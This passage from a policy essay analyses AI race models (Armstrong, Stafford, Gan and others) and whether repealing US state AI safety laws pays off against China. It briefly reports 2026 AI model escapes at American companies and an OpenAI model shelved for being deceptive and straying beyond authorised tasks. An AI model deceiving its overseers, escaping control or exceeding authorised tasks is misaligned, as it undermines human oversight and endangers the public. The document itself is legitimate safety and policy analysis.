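A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own level of safety. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

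| | Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, because a team that would rarely win has less to lose by cutting corners on safety. Lower enmity between teams always reduces it. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. Published measurements of a narrow lead, such as CAISI's, could therefore make a race more dangerous.

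When every team knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap between the top two, Δ. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* is Δ/*e*, so if the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.25, the risk of disaster is 75%. Doubling the lead reduces the risk to 50%.

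In this model, a larger lead makes the race safer, as Leopold Aschenbrenner hoped. The leader uses its whole lead for safety because it wants to avoid a disaster and knows exactly how much care it can take without being overtaken.

The model also supports part of the China-race argument. A safety rule that binds only one team can fail to reduce the risk, even when the same rule for both teams would reduce it a lot. Suppose the lead is 0.25 and a law requires only the leader to have a safety level of at least 0.5. The second team can then win with a safety level just under 0.25, so the law changes the winner but leaves the risk at about 75%. If the law binds both teams, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.75 without losing, and the risk falls to 25%.

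But in this model, every increase in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. The frontier safety laws that states have passed take up very little of developers' time, so they are much less likely to change who wins.

### When a lead makes the other side reckless

In that model, a losing team does no harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops this assumption. In its model, two countries learn about a dangerous technology over time, partly by luck, and each repeatedly chooses whether to deploy it or wait. A country that deploys can use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both countries. Both countries consider a disaster worse than losing, but the difference shrinks as the enmity between them grows.

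A country that is hopelessly behind gives up, and the race becomes fairly safe. A country that is only somewhat behind may deploy a technology it barely understands, because it has little other chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner slightly behind near the finish who can win only by cutting a corner. The leader may then hurry too, to win before its rival causes a disaster. If the follower catches up, it can be more careful, since it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

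A lead therefore lowers the risk if enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, but raises it if enmity is high and the follower can do a lot with what it has.

China looks capable of catching up, since its best models are only months behind America's. If Beijing thinks an American victory would be almost as bad as an AI disaster, adding a month to the American lead could increase the danger. A lead of several years might reduce the danger, but repealing some reporting duties would not produce a lead that long.

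Roussel and colleagues find a similar tension. In their model, a country can pause, which carries no risk, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Suppose the winner gets everything and a small advantage in capability matters a lot. If the countries are level, the model's formulas imply that each will stick to a joint pause as long as it thinks loss of control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one country has enough of a lead to win 88% of the time when both behave alike, it will stick to the pause even if it fears loss of control much less than that. But the follower will stick to it only if it thinks loss of control is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

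Some models don't include a lead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies two identical countries that can speed up by spending less on reducing risk. Each is likely to do so when the benefit of being first outweighs the harm from the extra risk. When the harm is greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared risks such as misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation.

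#### Can safety research backfire?

Making AI safer can make a disaster more likely in the model of Stafford and colleagues, because people take more risks with a technology that seems safer. In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one country is ahead. Both countries can hold back from using the most powerful version of the technology when each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but both always use it when that chance is below about 17%. A safety advance that cut the risk from each use from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster.

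This complicates Rendall and colleagues' advice to share methods for keeping AI under control. But the effect is weaker between bitter rivals, who may use the dangerous version anyway. If Washington and Beijing are already determined to race, making their systems safer probably helps.

### How much safety a lead could buy

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leader that is six months ahead and stops to do safety research. The follower takes 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because at first it gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and once the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn from them.

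In an illustrative scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed. It falls to 29% if the leader uses its 12-month lead for safety research and then carries on. The scenario assumes that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. If the research were much less effective, the lead would reduce the risk by much less.

The 29% also depends on the leader making the world safe when it finishes, for example by using its AI to stop the follower's AI from doing damage. If the follower's programme is also completed, the same pause lowers the risk from 99% to only 94%, or to 47% if the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety. A country that doesn't expect to stop its rival's programme therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research, despite the danger that Stafford and colleagues describe.

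Gan finds that some safety rules increase the danger when only the leader follows them. A cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe slows the leader most near the end, when its AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up and build a dangerous system of its own. The leader's own risk falls, but the global risk rises from 80% to 97%. A rule that limits research to 5% of computing power throughout and reserves 25% for safety cuts the global risk to 41%.

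This is a better argument against certain rules than the usual complaint about paperwork, because it explains how a rule could increase the risk of losing control of AI. It applies to strict limits on development that bind one country at a late stage. California and New York have no such limits.

Better security, which a safety rule could require, would help more reliably. Halving the rate at which the leader's discoveries reach the follower would let the leader pause for about 15 months and cut the risk to 18%.

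### The effect of a repeal in numbers

Suppose Congress is deciding whether to repeal a safety rule. Let *w* be the chance that the United States is first to build AI powerful enough to decide the race. Let *m* be the chance of losing control if the United States is first, and *n* the chance if China is. A controlled American win is worth 1, a controlled Chinese win is worth *v*, and loss of control is worth 0. The expected value of the future is then:

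*w*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *n*)*v*

The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Let *w* be 0.8 and *v* be 0.3, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.7 in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The repeal raises *w* to 0.82, but it also raises *m*, because American developers take less care. It does more good than harm only if the rise in *m* is smaller than this:

0.02 × [(1 − *m*) − (1 − *n*)*v*] ÷ 0.82

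The part in square brackets is how much better it is for the United States to be first than for China to be.

| | Chance the US loses control (*m*) | Chance China loses control (*n*) | Expected value before the repeal | Largest rise in *m* for which the repeal pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control is fairly easy | 20% | 20% | 0.69 | 1.4 points |
| Control is hard | 70% | 70% | 0.26 | 0.5 points |
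| Only the US is careful | 20% | 70% | 0.66 | 1.7 points |

If control is fairly easy, an American win is worth 0.8 on average and a Chinese win 0.24. Being first matters a good deal, so it is worth taking some extra risk to improve the odds of an American win.

If control is hard, an American win is worth only 0.3 on average, because the winner loses control of what it has built seven times out of ten. A Chinese win is worth 0.09. An American win is still better, but the difference has shrunk from 0.56 to 0.21, so a much smaller increase in risk would cancel the benefit of the repeal. Cutting *m* by one percentage point would help as much as raising *w* by nearly four.

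This conclusion hardly depends on one's opinion of the Chinese government. If control is hard, the limit rises only from 0.5 points to 0.7 for someone who thinks a controlled Chinese win is worth nothing (*v* = 0).

If the United States is careful and China is not, a Chinese win will probably end in loss of control. Misalignment then becomes a reason to race, because beating China would help prevent a catastrophe. This is the best reply that supporters of racing have to people who fear misalignment. But it works only if China is more likely than the United States to lose control. If the United States had a 70% chance of losing control and China 20%, the repeal would be justified only if it raised the risk of losing control by no more than about 0.15 percentage points.

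Two points is also a high estimate of how much repealing the laws now in dispute would raise *w*. By the rough estimates for Anthropic, complying with them delays a developer by hours a year, which would hardly change who wins. If a repeal raised *w* by only a hundredth as much, the most extra risk it could justify would also be about a hundredth as large, or 0.014 points when control is fairly easy. A defender of the law would need to show only that it prevents slightly more risk than that, but a law that companies can satisfy with a weak safety plan might not prevent even that much.

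#### If China deregulates in response

Suppose Beijing reacts by dropping some of its own rules, and Chinese developers win back half of what the repeal gained. Then *w* rises only to 0.81, and *n* rises by one point. The largest acceptable rise in *m* falls to about 0.6 points if control is fairly easy, 0.2 if it is hard and 0.8 if only the United States is careful. If China wins back the whole gain, the repeal can't be worthwhile, since both countries take more risk and neither has a better chance of being first.

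So far China's carelessness has mattered only if China wins. This is a strong assumption, because a misaligned system could do enormous damage even if its developer came second. Suppose instead that both countries eventually build such systems, that the future goes well only if both keep control, and that the two risks are independent. The expected value is then:

(1 − *m*)(1 − *n*)[*w* + (1 − *w*)*v*]

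If China does not respond, a careful United States facing a careless China can now accept a rise in *m* of up to about 1.3 points, down from 1.7. This is the same limit as when both countries are careful. Being first no longer protects anyone from a careless rival, so the rival's carelessness is not a reason to race.

Provoking that rival also becomes very harmful. If the repeal leads China to raise *n* from 70% to 71%, its chance of keeping control falls from 30% to 29%, a loss of a thirtieth. The gain from America's better odds of winning is only about a sixtieth. The repeal then does more harm than good even if American developers take no extra risk.

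The formulas also leave out the possibility that neither country builds such a system for now. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, calculates when two rivals would both prefer to keep to a joint pause. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of losing control is enough for both to prefer the pause, as long as each can be sure the other has stopped.

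That assurance gets harder to provide over time. Gan points out that both countries would probably keep adding computers during a pause, so the longer it lasted, the faster a follower that cheated could catch up. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. In Gan's example, inspections stay worth their cost to both governments for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. A pause is therefore most useful to governments that have already worked out how to inspect each other's data centres.

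### Is an American developer more careful?

The race models don't settle this. The basic version of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives both rivals the same risk of misalignment. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, but this is not a finding about China.

There is some reason to think a Chinese winner would be careless. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team behind can win only by taking less care than the leader. If China came from behind to win, it might have done so by skipping tests. But it might also have won by stealing an American model, or because American developers stopped to fix a fault, and we could infer little from either about how careful Chinese developers were.

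The direct evidence, such as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, is mostly about misuse. A company that is lax about misuse may be lax about misalignment too, but there seems to be no published comparison of how often American and Chinese models pursue aims their developers did not intend.

American companies publish more about their safety plans than Chinese companies do. But the best-documented escapes of 2026 happened at American companies, and several of those companies had weakened earlier promises to pause. The record of escapes may partly reflect greater openness, since a Chinese company might not have disclosed one. American models are also more capable, and so better able to escape. Whatever the reason, that record makes it hard to put the American risk at 20% and the Chinese risk at 70% with any confidence.

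If American developers are more careful than Chinese ones partly because of rules and public scrutiny, repealing the rules would reduce the safety advantage of an American win. People who support repeal because they think an American win would be safer would then have a reason to keep the rules.

### Do companies spend a lead on safety?

AI companies sometimes hold back models that do poorly in safety tests. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests for misalignment. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than OpenAI wanted and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

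This is the best example of a company accepting a delay because of misalignment, and it happened while other American companies were close behind. OpenAI seems to have lost little from the delay. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI found roughly level with Anthropic's best public model. But the release also suggests that OpenAI kept developing new models while it held the faulty one back. Shelving a release protects customers and may give researchers time to find out what went wrong, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than the year-long halt in Gan's model.

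Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a fairly good example of a developer using its lead to take precautions. Epoch AI judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave up some sales for about two months, until it released Fable 5, so that selected organisations could fix their software first.

However, Anthropic was mainly worried about what hackers would do with Mythos, and keeping customers away from a model does little about misalignment.

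Competition has also pushed companies the other way. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from months. Neither shortcut led to a known catastrophe, and the models were far weaker than today's. But both show that a company under pressure to release a model may cut testing time.

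The pressure in such cases comes largely from other American companies. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Anthropic's best public model within about a week of that model's release. Repealing a safety rule lets all American developers move faster but does not reduce this pressure.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing laboratories and leaves out foreign rivals. Each laboratory improves its chance of winning a commercial prize by hurrying, but all three share the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe on the way. If a rule held all three to the single pace that maximised their own combined payoff, they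 would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. The laboratories would prefer this outcome, but each would gain by going faster than the rule allowed. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

The percentages come from the same illustrative scenario as Gan's work on countries, but the basic point is convincing without them. A company that delays bears the whole commercial cost but gets only part of the benefit.

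On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk somewhat, but not to slow the race. Companies might use the extra safety as a reason to speed up. In Gan's model, when all laboratories must devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they also put more into making AI more capable, and the risk falls only to 54%.

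A limit on speed would do more, but a rule that made American developers take 69 months would give China far more time than it needs to overtake them. When Gan caps the delay from a common rule at 12 months, the risk falls from 75% to 47%. In Gan's model of two countries, 12 months is also how long a leader with a six-month lead can stop before its follower catches up. A common American rule could therefore use much of the lead for safety, but a 12-month delay would leave hardly any margin for error in the estimate of the lead.
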